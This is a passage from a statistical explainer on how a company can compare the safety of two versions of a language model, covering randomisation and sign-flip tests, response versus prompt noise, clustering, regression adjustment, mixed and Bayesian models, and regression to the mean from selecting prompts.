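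The company can prevent this by flipping a coin for each prompt to decide which version runs first. The units are then the two time slots for each prompt, and the coin randomly assigns one version to each slot. This makes flipping signs a randomisation test, in Zhang and Zhao's strict sense, of the hypothesis that the version makes no difference to the result in either slot. The test stays valid even if the second run always does worse, because each version is equally likely to run second. If the company flips one coin for a batch of ten prompts, it has to flip the signs of those ten together.

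Reviewers should see the answers in random order without knowing which version wrote them. A reviewer who expects the retrained model to be safer may mark it more leniently, so the marks can differ between versions even if the responses have the same distribution. Removing the version's name may not hide it if retraining changed the model's style, for instance by adding a stock warning. When a language model marks two answers side by side, their order can also affect the marks. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options in tests of social bias, and presented every pair in both orders because models can favour an option for its position.

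### Response noise and prompt noise

One run per prompt mixes two kinds of variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them with the law of total variance. If $D$ is the difference between two models on one randomly drawn prompt, with one run of each, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[D\mid\text{prompt}]\big)}_{\text{prompt noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}\big(\operatorname{Var}[D\mid\text{prompt}]\big)}_{\text{response noise}}.$$

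Running each prompt more times and averaging the results reduces response noise, but only more prompts reduce prompt noise. Someone who cares only about a specific set of questions, such as the published questions for a driving theory test, can ignore prompt noise.

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much pairing and averaging can help when models solve about half of the problems.

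| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Paired by problem, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired by problem, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging helps this much because response noise is usually larger than prompt noise once the comparison is paired. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from prompt noise was typically less than half of that from response noise. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, the standard error from prompt noise was about a sixth of that from response noise for two models trained from the same starting point. Averaging over 36 runs would cut the total standard error for those two models to about a quarter.

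The balance also depends on the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, response noise made up most of the total noise at a temperature of 0.8, while prompt noise made up most of it at 0.2. The total stayed about the same. All of these figures come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether they carry over to other evaluations, such as safety evaluations.

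Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to find the opposite, but they measured the uncertainty of a single model's score. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two prompt templates. On average, 80% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs, and for the median model even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%. Most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from some problems being much harder than others, and pairing two models cancels the difficulty they share. They also used a temperature of 0.3, where less response noise is expected.

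In the same study, pooling all 495 runs of a model and treating them as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

You can't tell from a test's arithmetic which kind of noise its user has in mind. Wang shows that with one run per question, the sign test, which randomises which model wins each question, and the bootstrap, which redraws the questions, give nearly the same answer. For the company's nine prompts on which the two versions differed, the sign test gives the net number of wins a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9}=3$, and the bootstrap gives $\sqrt{9-7^2/40}\approx2.8$.

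### Two intervals from the same answers

Repeated runs let the company separate the two questions. Suppose it runs each version five times on each of the 40 prompts.

| Number of prompts | Old version unsafe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The average difference is −(4 × 1 + 10 × 0.4)/40 = −0.20. For the tested prompts, only response noise matters. With $R$ runs per version on each of $n$ prompts, and observed unsafe shares $\hat a_i$ and $\hat b_i$, the estimated variance is

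$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat a_i(1-\hat a_i)+\hat b_i(1-\hat b_i)}{R-1}.$$

Only the ten prompts with mixed results contribute to the variance. Each adds (0.24 + 0.16)/4 = 0.1 to its numerator, so the variance is 1/1,600 and the standard error is 0.025. The 95% interval runs from −0.25 to −0.15.

If we treat the 40 prompts as independent draws from a population, the standard error depends on how much the 40 prompt-level differences vary. It is 0.051, which gives an interval from −0.30 to −0.10, twice as wide. For incident prompts, that population is a hypothetical set of similar complaints, not next year's traffic.

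The company could not calculate the narrower interval from one run per prompt, because it could not tell a prompt that always fails from one that happened to fail. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for a single system's score. If half the tasks in a set always succeed and half always fail, the average of one run per task is exactly right. But the results look just like those from tasks that each succeed half the time, where the average can be far from the true score. An interval with 95% coverage for every possible set of tasks must allow for both cases, and for 100 tasks its expected width is at least about three percentage points. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly to measure the two kinds of noise.

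The simple interval above relies on a normal approximation. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives intervals that are valid for any fixed set of prompts and any number of runs. For every possible distribution of success probabilities across the prompts, the method computes how many prompts should succeed at least once, at least twice and so on, and how much those counts should vary between repeats on the same prompts. It keeps the distributions that fit the data, and the interval is the range of values they give for the quantity being estimated.

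A company could also use these intervals for quantities other than averages, such as the share of its prompts on which a version is unsafe at least half the time. In simulations, the intervals from every method with a proven guarantee contained the true value every time. A common bootstrap, which treats the observed shares as if they were the true probabilities, had too little coverage in 41 of 135 settings. The guarantee makes the new intervals wider, and on real data with up to 128 runs per problem they were wider than those of a competing method whose guarantees hold only for large samples.

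The share of prompts that could ever get an unsafe answer is the hardest safety quantity to estimate. Repeated runs can give a useful lower bound on it, but not an upper one, since a prompt that never failed may still have a small probability of failing. At 95% confidence, five safe answers in a row are compatible with an unsafe probability as high as 45%, and 128 in a row with one as high as 2.3%.

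### Flipping whole families of prompts

Incident reports often repeat each other. Suppose the nine differing prompts in the original one-run test come from three families, covering children's doses, mixing alcohol with medicines, and fasting. The new version wins 3–0 in each of the first two families and 2–1 in the third, so the net scores are 3, 3 and 1. If the company flips the signs of whole families, there are only $2^3=8$ patterns. Only the all-plus and all-minus patterns give a total at least 7 away from zero, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25.

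Both p-values are correct, but they rest on different null hypotheses. The value of 0.039 assumes that the two versions have the same response distribution on each of these prompts, while 0.25 assumes that each family as a whole is equally likely to favour either version. The company needs the second calculation to draw conclusions about other families of prompts. With three families it cannot get a p-value below 0.25, however many prompts each family contains. A later section covers the extra variance from having so few sources.

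Whether to cluster therefore depends on where the randomness comes from. Two paraphrases of a question about children's doses will have similar probabilities of an unsafe answer. If the prompts are fixed, those probabilities are fixed too, and their similarity doesn't make the runs dependent. The similarity matters when prompts are drawn at random in families, because drawing a family brings in all its paraphrases at once. Runs can also share randomness through, for example, a common seed, a cached answer or a reviewer who marks a whole family in one sitting. The company should then flip all the runs that share a source of randomness together. Mixed models, covered in the next section, handle the same problem by assuming a distribution for the shared randomness.

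Ding and colleagues used family-level flipping for FDE-Bench. Its 136 tasks form 14 families whose members share structure, and each of seven models attempted every task once. Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite solved 52.9%. Of the $2^{14}=16{,}384$ ways to flip the families, 24 give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.0015. Claude-Sonnet-5 solved 72.8%. When it is compared with Gemini-3.6-Flash, 9,728 of the 16,384 ways give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.59.

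Nobody drew the 14 families at random, so applying the p-value of 0.0015 to new kinds of task requires assuming that the labels are interchangeable for each family. Applying it to these 136 tasks doesn't require random sampling. If two models have the same response distribution on every task and all runs are independent, swapping their labels by family is as valid as swapping them by task, but it gives the test less power. For the same reason, the company's p-value of 0.25 doesn't contradict its 0.039.

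Clustering can also change how many leaderboard gaps a test seems large enough to detect. Kotawala examined the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For four pairs, the test was too small to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size shown. Treating the subjects as clusters raised that number to six. The higher number is relevant to someone who regards the 14 subjects as a sample of many possible ones, but not to someone who cares only about these questions.

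The company may want to know whether its retraining method makes models safer, rather than whether this particular new version is safer. Training is partly random, so another run of the same method would have produced a different model. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, such pairs differed significantly more often than the test's error rate allows, while on HellaSwag they did so less often. For a question about the method, all 40 of the new version's answers form a single cluster because they depend on one training run. Flipping that cluster's sign gives a p-value of 1, so the company would have to retrain several models to learn anything from this kind of test.

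## What regression adds and what it assumes

Most analysts would answer the company's question with a regression coefficient. A regression model describes each outcome as a sum of contributions from the arm, the site and other recorded features, plus a random part. Fitting the model gives an estimated effect, a standard error and a p-value. Random assignment justifies some of this output, and the rest depends on assumptions about the random part.

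The three-site test shows where those assumptions enter. None of its 15 filtered conversations was unsafe. Among the unfiltered ones, four of five were unsafe at the clinic, two of five at the bank and none at the council.

### Three models

The simplest choice is a *linear regression with a term for each site*:

$$Y_i=\alpha_{s(i)}+\tau W_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $W_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ got the filter and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha_s$ is the unsafe rate at site $s$ without the filter, $\tau$ is the filter's effect and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. Least squares estimates $\alpha_s$ and $\tau$ by minimising the sum of the squared errors. For the three-site test it gives $\tau=-0.40$, the same as Neyman's method.

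The conventional standard error of 0.120 comes from assuming that the errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance in every arm at every site. The equal-variance assumption looks wrong here, because outcomes varied in two of the control arms but in none of the filter arms. The model also gives every site the same effect, so it predicts an unsafe rate of −20% for filtered conversations at the council.

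*Logistic regression* avoids impossible rates by working with odds. If a conversation has probability $p$ of being unsafe, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The model is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\alpha_{s(i)}+\beta W_i,$$

and the filter adds the same amount $\beta$ to the log odds of every conversation. There is no separate error variance to estimate. The model treats each outcome as an independent toss of a coin with exactly the probability that the formula gives, and the standard error follows from that. In the three-site test, however, $\beta$ has no best value. Since no filtered conversation was unsafe, a more negative $\beta$ always fits better, and the software either gives a warning or prints an enormous coefficient with an enormous standard error.

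A *mixed model* estimates some coefficients as ordinary unknown numbers, called fixed effects, and treats others as draws from a distribution, called random effects. Suppose the company runs each prompt several times, and let $p_{ir}$ be the probability of an unsafe answer on run $r$ of prompt $i$. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{ir}}{1-p_{ir}}=\beta_0+a_{s(i)}+u_i+(\beta+b_{s(i)})W_{ir},$$

$$u_i\sim N(0,\sigma_u^2),\qquad a_s\sim N(0,\sigma_a^2),\qquad b_s\sim N(0,\sigma_b^2).$$

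The random effects are the difficulty $u_i$ of each prompt, the baseline risk $a_s$ of each site, and the difference $b_s$ between the filter's effect at a site and its average effect. The model assumes that these are all independent draws from normal distributions, whose standard deviations it estimates from the data. The standard error of $\beta$ depends on these standard deviations. Its square includes a term of about $\sigma_b^2/S$, where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of $b_s$ and $S$ is the number of sites. Adding prompts does not reduce this term. The company has three sites, so the model has to estimate $\sigma_b$ from only three site effects.

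In *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, Hunter, Miratrix and Porter (2023) call mixed models the prevailing framework for experiments in education and social policy, where pupils are grouped within schools and schools within districts.

### How site terms reweight the average

If the filter's effect differs between sites, the linear model's single $\tau$ is a weighted average of the site effects. With $n_s$ units at site $s$ and a share $p_s$ of them in the filter arm, least squares gives

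$$\hat\tau_{\text{reg}}=\frac{\sum_s n_sp_s(1-p_s)\,\hat\tau_s}{\sum_s n_sp_s(1-p_s)}.$$

The weights are larger for sites that split their units evenly, because an even split gives a more precise estimate of the difference. Suppose two sites have 100 units each, and the filter lowers the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points at one and has no effect at the other.

| Site | Units | Share filtered | Effect | $n_sp_s(1-p_s)$ | Share of weight |
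|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | −10 points | 25 | 74% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 0 points | 9 | 26% |

The regression gives −7.4 points, while the average effect on the 200 units is −5. If the sites swapped their splits, the regression would give −2.6 with the same filter and the same users. Both regression figures are calculated correctly, but they weight the sites differently. The weighting gives the most precise estimate if every site has the same effect and the same error variance, and it doesn't distort the estimate as long as the effects are equal. When effects differ, the company gets an average whose weights depend on an administrative decision about how many units to filter at each site.

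*Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands* (2026) treats the results of multi-site experiments in general as weighted averages of site effects, so choosing the weights means choosing the quantity to estimate. When sites differ in size, this choice remains even with equal splits. *Identifying and Estimating Principal Causal Effects in Multi-site Trials* (2018) distinguishes an average over sites from an average over individuals. *Robust Covariate Adjustment in Multi-Center Randomized Trials* (2025) points out that the two can differ when the size of a centre is related to the effect there. If the filter does least at the company's busiest site, the average over sites will show a larger benefit than the average over individuals. The tested-prompt effect and Neyman's estimate for stratified experiments both weight every unit equally.

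### Freedman's criticisms

Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, asked what regression estimates when random assignment is the only source of chance. He used Neyman's setup, in which potential outcomes are fixed and effects may differ from unit to unit. The regression model assumes the same effect for every unit and puts all remaining variation into an error term, but in Neyman's setup nothing random remains once the assignment is known. These differences cause three problems when a regression adjusts for a feature such as prompt difficulty.

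The estimate is generally biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and soon becomes small relative to the standard error. The conventional standard error can be wrong at any sample size, and adjustment can make the estimate less precise than a plain difference between the arms.

Freedman's example of the trouble with standard errors is an experiment in which a quarter of the subjects get treatment A, half get B and a quarter get C. The true variance of the estimated difference between A and C is about $6/n$. The regression formula gives $8/n$ if outcomes under B vary as much as those under A and C, and $5/n$ if their variance is a quarter as large. The formula pools the variation from all three groups, even though outcomes under B have no bearing on the difference between A and C. A company that tested two filters against a control would have the same problem.

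The conventional standard error can be worse when the two arms are of unequal size. In the earlier example of 100 filtered and 900 unfiltered conversations, with harm scores whose variance is 4 with the filter and 1 without, the conventional formula pools the two variances. The pooled variance is about 1.3 because most conversations are unfiltered. This gives a standard error of 0.12, when it should be about 0.20.

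### Lin's reply

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, accepted Neyman's setup and showed that in large samples these problems are either minor or easy to fix. The fix for precision is to let the feature have a different slope in each arm, by including its *interaction* with the intervention:

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau W_i+\gamma(x_i-\bar x)+\delta W_i(x_i-\bar x)+\varepsilon_i.$$

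Here $x_i$ might be a difficulty score for prompt $i$, and $\bar x$ is the average score over all tested prompts. Fitting this equation is equivalent to fitting one line to the filtered outcomes and another to the unfiltered ones, then comparing the lines at $\bar x$.

Lin explains the idea with an old example from survey sampling. A researcher wants to know the average area of a plant's leaves, and can weigh every leaf but measure the area of only a few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, the researcher should revise the estimated area upwards. The prompts in the filter arm are like the measured leaves, because the company knows the difficulty of every prompt but sees filtered outcomes only for the prompts in that arm. Likewise, it sees control outcomes only for the prompts in the control arm.

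Forcing both arms to share one slope causes the loss of precision. Suppose the outcome rises by 10 per unit of $x$ in an arm with nine tenths of the subjects, and by 2 in the smaller arm. If the large arm's average $x$ is one unit below the average for all subjects, the small arm's must be nine units above it. The right correction adds 10 to the large arm's average outcome and subtracts 9 × 2 = 18 from the small arm's, which changes the difference by 28. The shared slope is about 9.2, because most of the data are from the large arm, so it adds 9.2 and subtracts 82.8, which changes the difference by 92. If the arms were the same size, the errors in the two corrections would cancel.

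Lin simulated 40,000 assignments of 1,000 subjects for each of several splits, under conditions chosen to be unfavourable to regression. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate across the assignments.

| Share in treatment arm | No adjustment | One shared slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.093 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.099 |

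The *robust* or "sandwich" formula corrects the standard error by using the size of each unit's own residual instead of a single pooled variance. In large samples, the resulting standard error is either right or too large, even if the outcomes don't follow straight lines. For a plain comparison of two arms, one version of the formula reproduces Neyman's variance estimate exactly. In the example with 100 and 900 conversations, it would give a standard error of about 0.20.

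None of this requires random sampling, because Lin's proofs treat the subjects in the experiment as the whole population of interest. When the features are site labels, the regression with separate slopes estimates a difference at each site and averages these differences, weighting each by the site's size. For sites A and B, this gives −5.

However, the guarantees hold only in large samples. The arms have to be much larger than the number of features, and a few extreme units can make the robust standard error too small. The company should not rely on that standard error with five conversations per arm at each site. Adjustment may also improve precision only slightly. In Lin's example from a Canadian university, adjusting the first-year grades of 157 male students for their school grades lowered the standard error only from 0.158 to 0.146. Lin thought the best reasons to prefer unadjusted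 estimates were that readers can follow them, and that analysts who may choose among adjustments can search for one that gives the result they like.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) adds that a stratified draw often captures the same gains in precision without these costs.

### Why odds ratios don't average

Logistic regression has another problem, which remains even if the model is correct and the test is very large. Suppose half the prompts are hard and half are easy.

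| Prompts | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 90% | 50% | 1/9 |
| Easy | 50% | 10% | 1/9 |
| All | 70% | 30% | 1/5.4 |

The filter divides the odds by 9 for both hard and easy prompts, but it divides the overall odds by only 5.4. A logistic regression gives 9 if it includes a term for difficulty and 5.4 if it doesn't. The two estimates differ because the log odds of an average rate are not the same as the average of the log odds. Chance imbalance is not the cause, since both arms have the same mix of prompts. The drop in the unsafe rate, by contrast, is 40 points in all three rows.

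Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, showed that the logistic regression coefficient tends to overstate the difference in overall log odds. In one simulated experiment with 5,000 subjects, the true difference was 0.939 and the coefficient averaged 1.134. With a different feature in the model, the coefficient was near 3 and the true difference was still near 1. Freedman also questioned the model itself. Random assignment makes a subject's arm independent of everything about the subject before assignment, but it doesn't make each subject's outcome random, as the model assumes, or make the filter add the same amount to everybody's log odds.

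The company can fix this by using the fitted model to predict the probability of an unsafe answer to each tested prompt, both with and without the filter, and then comparing the two averages. In the table's example, these averages are 30% and 70%. Freedman proved that this comparison converges on the right answer in large experiments even when the logistic model is wrong. In the simulation with 5,000 subjects, the comparison averaged 0.937. The proof fails for some similar models, including the closely related probit.

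With balanced arms, averaging can move an odds ratio towards 1 but not past it, so it can't explain why the raw rates and the adjusted odds ratio pointed in opposite directions in the 2026 trial of AI Consult. Freedman advised researchers to compare plain rates before fitting any model, and to ask questions if the model changes the answer.

### Treating prompts as draws from a distribution

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) noted that published language model evaluation scores rarely had standard errors, and proposed a framework for calculating them. The framework assumes that the test questions were drawn at random from an unseen "super-population". The standard error of the average score is then the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of questions.

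If questions come in groups, the formula must also include the correlations within each group. Including them tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller acknowledges that the super-population is hypothetical. It is Fisher's hypothetical infinite population, with test questions in place of measurements.

A mixed model makes the same assumption and adds a shape for the distribution. How much this matters depends on which random effects the model includes. When both versions answer every prompt, a prompt's difficulty cancels out of the comparison in a linear model, so it doesn't matter whether the difficulties follow a bell curve. Variation in the *effect* between prompts doesn't cancel. In the earlier example of 40 prompts with five runs of each version, the standard error was 0.025 for those 40 prompts and 0.051 for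 a population of similar ones. A linear mixed model in which each prompt has its own random effect of the new version gives 0.051. About three quarters of the squared standard error comes from treating the 40 prompts as random draws, and that part doesn't belong there if the company cares only about these 40.

The difficulties of incident prompts are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. They probably cluster at the high end, and one user may have filed several of the prompts. Even a distribution that fitted well would describe only the prompts that people report.

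*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities an evaluator might want to know. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalised accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, compares ways of estimating both for 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

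NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows how the choice between benchmark and generalised accuracy affects the intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Miller's simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalised accuracy, but a mixed model gives narrower intervals there if one accepts more assumptions about the questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer who asks only whether one model is "significantly better" could get either answer.

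The mixed model also provides information that an average can't. It showed that the chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were especially difficult for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. A company that conditions on its reviewers' guesses about which prompts are hard may therefore gain less than it hopes.

A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about small tables, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, their scores differed less between questions, and their answers to the same question varied more. In a safety test, the first pattern would suggest that particular prompts need fixing, and the second that failures could occur on almost any prompt.

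The output still depends on including the right random effects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157, close to what it would be if the models had answered different questions. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 0.0130, near the 0.0128 from a simple paired analysis. In an early version of a simulation in the same paper, a mixed model missed the clustering in the data because the software estimated both variances as zero.

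### A hospital trial analysed both ways

The Australian trial that removed weekend health services from six wards in random order shows how far a model's result can differ from the one that the randomisation supports. *What is a randomization test?* compares the randomisation test, based on the 720 possible orders, with a linear model that assumes independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. Both estimate the same regression coefficient, for the logarithm of length of stay, with the same three sets of adjustments.

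| Adjusted for | Randomisation test: p | Randomisation test: 90% interval | Linear model: p | Linear model: 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | −0.09 to 0.72 | below 0.0001 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| Ward | 0.004 | 0.06 to 0.30 | below 0.0001 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Ward and month | 0.007 | 0.06 to 0.31 | 0.0001 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

Without adjustment, 60 of the 720 orders give a difference at least as large as the real one, which is weak evidence. The linear model treats every patient as separate evidence about the services, and its interval is about an eighth as wide. But only the order of the wards was random, and patients in the same ward share its staff and the date it lost its services.

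The linear model's first two intervals do not overlap. Stays were getting longer throughout the trial, and patients without weekend services came later on average, so a model that leaves out the month attributes some of the trend to the loss of services. The randomisation test allows for the trend even when the model leaves out the month. Patients without services come later on average under every order, so the trend raises the coefficient under the other 719 orders too. This is why the test's second and third rows nearly agree.

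After full adjustment, both methods show that stays got longer. The randomisation interval corresponds to an increase of 6% to 36%, if the effect was the same for every patient and did not change over time.

### A regression coefficient inside a randomisation test

The company can combine a regression with a randomisation test by using the coefficient on the filter as the test statistic and refitting the regression for every redrawn assignment. The adjusted results in the randomisation columns use this method. The test is valid under the sharp null hypothesis for any statistic, so its false positive rate is at most 5% even if the regression is badly wrong. A good model makes the test more likely to detect a real effect. Freedman also recommended this method for anyone who wants to test with a model-based adjustment.

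The gain can be large. In the earlier test with six hard and six easy prompts, a perfect filter made every hard prompt safe. Using the plain difference between the arms, the ordinary test detected the filter in 28% of draws and the conditional test in 43%. If the statistic is instead the filter's coefficient from a linear regression with a term for difficulty, the test detects the filter in all but two of the 924 draws. When the filter arm has three hard prompts, only 20 of the 924 assignments match the observed coefficient of −0.5, for a p-value of 0.022. The p-value is 0.016 with two or four hard prompts and 0.006 with one or five. In the two draws where the test misses the filter, all the hard prompts land in the same arm, so there are no prompts of equal difficulty to compare between arms.

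This test guarantees the 5% limit on false positives over all draws, but unlike the conditional test, it doesn't guarantee that limit for each split of the hard prompts. Suppose the filter is useless, one hard prompt always gets a safe answer and the other five never do. If the filter arm has only one hard prompt, there is a one in six chance that it is the safe one, in which case the company will see a p-value of 0.006. The company can combine the two methods by using the regression coefficient and redrawing only assignments with the observed split.

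The company has to choose the regression before it sees the outcomes, as with any test statistic. The procedure doesn't change what the coefficient means, so a logistic coefficient with a valid p-value is still a poor estimate of the change in the overall odds.

### Where models help

A randomisation test cannot answer some questions, and a statistical model may then be the only option. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue for using models when evaluations yield very little data. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and they note that one attempt at a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Their software fits *hierarchical Bayesian* models, which are mixed models that also start from a prior distribution for every unknown. They recommend these models especially when each evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

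The benefit comes from *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups. In the simplest version, with an estimate $\hat\tau_s$ and standard error $e_s$ at site $s$, an average effect $\bar\tau$ and a standard deviation $\omega$ of effects between sites,

$$\tilde\tau_s=\lambda_s\hat\tau_s+(1-\lambda_s)\bar\tau,\qquad \lambda_s=\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+e_s^2}.$$

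Suppose the company had 40 customers with a few test conversations each. One customer's unsafe rate falls by 30 points with a standard error of 20, the average fall is 5 points, and effects vary between customers with a standard deviation of 10. Then $\lambda_s=100/500=0.2$, and the pooled estimate for that customer is a fall of 10 points. This is a sensible guess if the customer is similar to many of the others. If it is a clinic and the other 39 are shops, the filter may reduce the unsafe rate far more there, and pooling removes most of that difference from the estimate.

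The worked examples in *HiBayES* also show how much the prior can matter. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, which Luettgau and colleagues consider the more intuitive answer. That answer reflects a choice to weight domains equally, similar to the choice between weighting sites equally and weighting users equally.

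Two domains also provide very little information about how much domains vary in general. The prior implied a difference of something like 0.1 in log odds between domains, but these two differ by about 1.8. An interval for overall performance that uses such a prior depends heavily on it.

They call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies wholly inside the other's, a rule that would be risky in a safety test. A very small test gives wide intervals, so this can easily happen even when the models differ.

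Rare harms raise a similar issue. If two of 500 unfiltered answers are unsafe and none of 500 filtered answers are, the randomisation test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.25, and ordinary logistic regression gives no finite estimate of the filter's effect. A Bayesian model can give one, and if its prior reflects good evidence from tests of similar filters, that estimate may be the best available. It would then be based mostly on evidence about those other filters.

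Missing outcomes require a model because random assignment determines only which arm an answer is in, not whether anyone marks it. Suppose reviewers mark 90 of 100 filtered answers, find four unsafe and leave the other ten unmarked. The unsafe rate for all 100 is then between 4% and 14%. A model can narrow this to about 4.4% by assuming that unmarked answers are unsafe as often as marked answers to similar prompts. That assumption is reasonable if the ten are unmarked because a reviewer fell ill, but much less so if reviewers skipped the longest and most alarming answers.

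Regression models are also well suited to measuring how much the effect varies between sites. In the three-site test, the estimated effects of −80, −40 and 0 points have a standard deviation of 40 points. Some of that spread is noise, and subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance reduces the standard deviation to about 36. With only three sites, this estimate is very uncertain. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024) develops such estimates for experiments with few units per site.

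It also corrects for a bias that arises when testing whether an intervention helps more at sites that were less safe to begin with. The control arm's average is used both to measure how unsafe a site was and to calculate the estimated effect, so a site whose control arm happened to get the worst conversations will look both riskier and more improved. In the three-site test, no filtered conversation was unsafe, so each site's estimated effect is the negative of its control rate. A regression of the effects on the control rates would fit perfectly, even if chance alone had decided which control arms got the unsafe conversations.

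## When the choice of prompts does break the comparison

The regression of site effects on control rates used the same answers twice, and selecting prompts can introduce the same error. To check a selection rule, the company should ask whether the random assignment could have affected which prompts were included, and whether the rule used any outcomes that the comparison also counts.

If the answer to both questions is no, the comparison is valid for the chosen prompts, even if the choice was unusual. Prompts from incident reports meet this condition as long as every answer in the comparison is new. Deliberately hard prompts also meet it, though the results may not carry over to ordinary traffic. If the answer to either question is yes, the selection can make two versions that behave identically appear different.

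### Prompts kept because the old version failed

Suppose the old and new versions of a model are identical, and each gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts. If the company ran both once on every prompt, it would get roughly these results.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 810 | 90 |
| **Old version unsafe** | 90 | 10 |

The 90 prompts that favour the new version balance the 90 that favour the old one. Suppose the company runs the old version first, keeps the 100 or so prompts that it failed, and runs only the new version on those. The new version fails about 10 of them. Unsafe answers seem to have dropped from 100 to 10, although the two versions have the same overall failure rate. The company has kept the bottom row of the table and thrown away the top row, which held every prompt that could have favoured the old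 version. With 90 wins for the new version and none for the old, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

This is *regression to the mean*. Results picked for being extreme owe some of their extremeness to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. How far they fall back depends on how much the prompts differ. If prompt $i$ has probability $a_i$ of an unsafe answer, with average $\bar a$ over the whole collection, the share of kept prompts that would fail again with the same version is about

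$$\frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i}=\bar a+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{\bar a}.$$

All three collections below have an average unsafe rate of 10%.

| Collection of 1,000 prompts | Kept prompts that fail again | Apparent improvement from no change |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 10% | 90% |
| 50 always fail, 950 fail 5.3% of the time | 53% | 47% |
| 100 always fail, 900 never do | 100% | 0% |

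The company can't tell from one run which of these it has. Two warning signs are that the old version scores zero on the test set, and that its results come from a log while the new version's come from a run.

Running both versions again on the kept prompts fixes this. In the first collection, each version then fails about 10 of the 100. The answers from the first run are used only to choose the prompts. If the two versions have the same response distribution on every kept prompt, each pair of new answers is equally likely to occur the other way round, so the sign-flip test is as valid for this list as for any other.

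Rerunning the old version is only useful if its answers can differ from those in the first run. If it always gives the same answer to a prompt, or if the company reuses the seed from the first run, it will fail all 100 prompts again. The comparison then only measures how the new version does on prompts the old one failed.

Even with fresh runs, the measured effect applies only to the selected prompts. Suppose the old version always fails on 100 of the 1,000 prompts and the new version always fails on a different 100. On the prompts where the old version failed, the new version never fails, so rejecting equal response distributions is correct. But the unsafe rate over all 1,000 prompts is unchanged. To catch failures that retraining introduced, the company also needs to test prompts that the old version answered safely.

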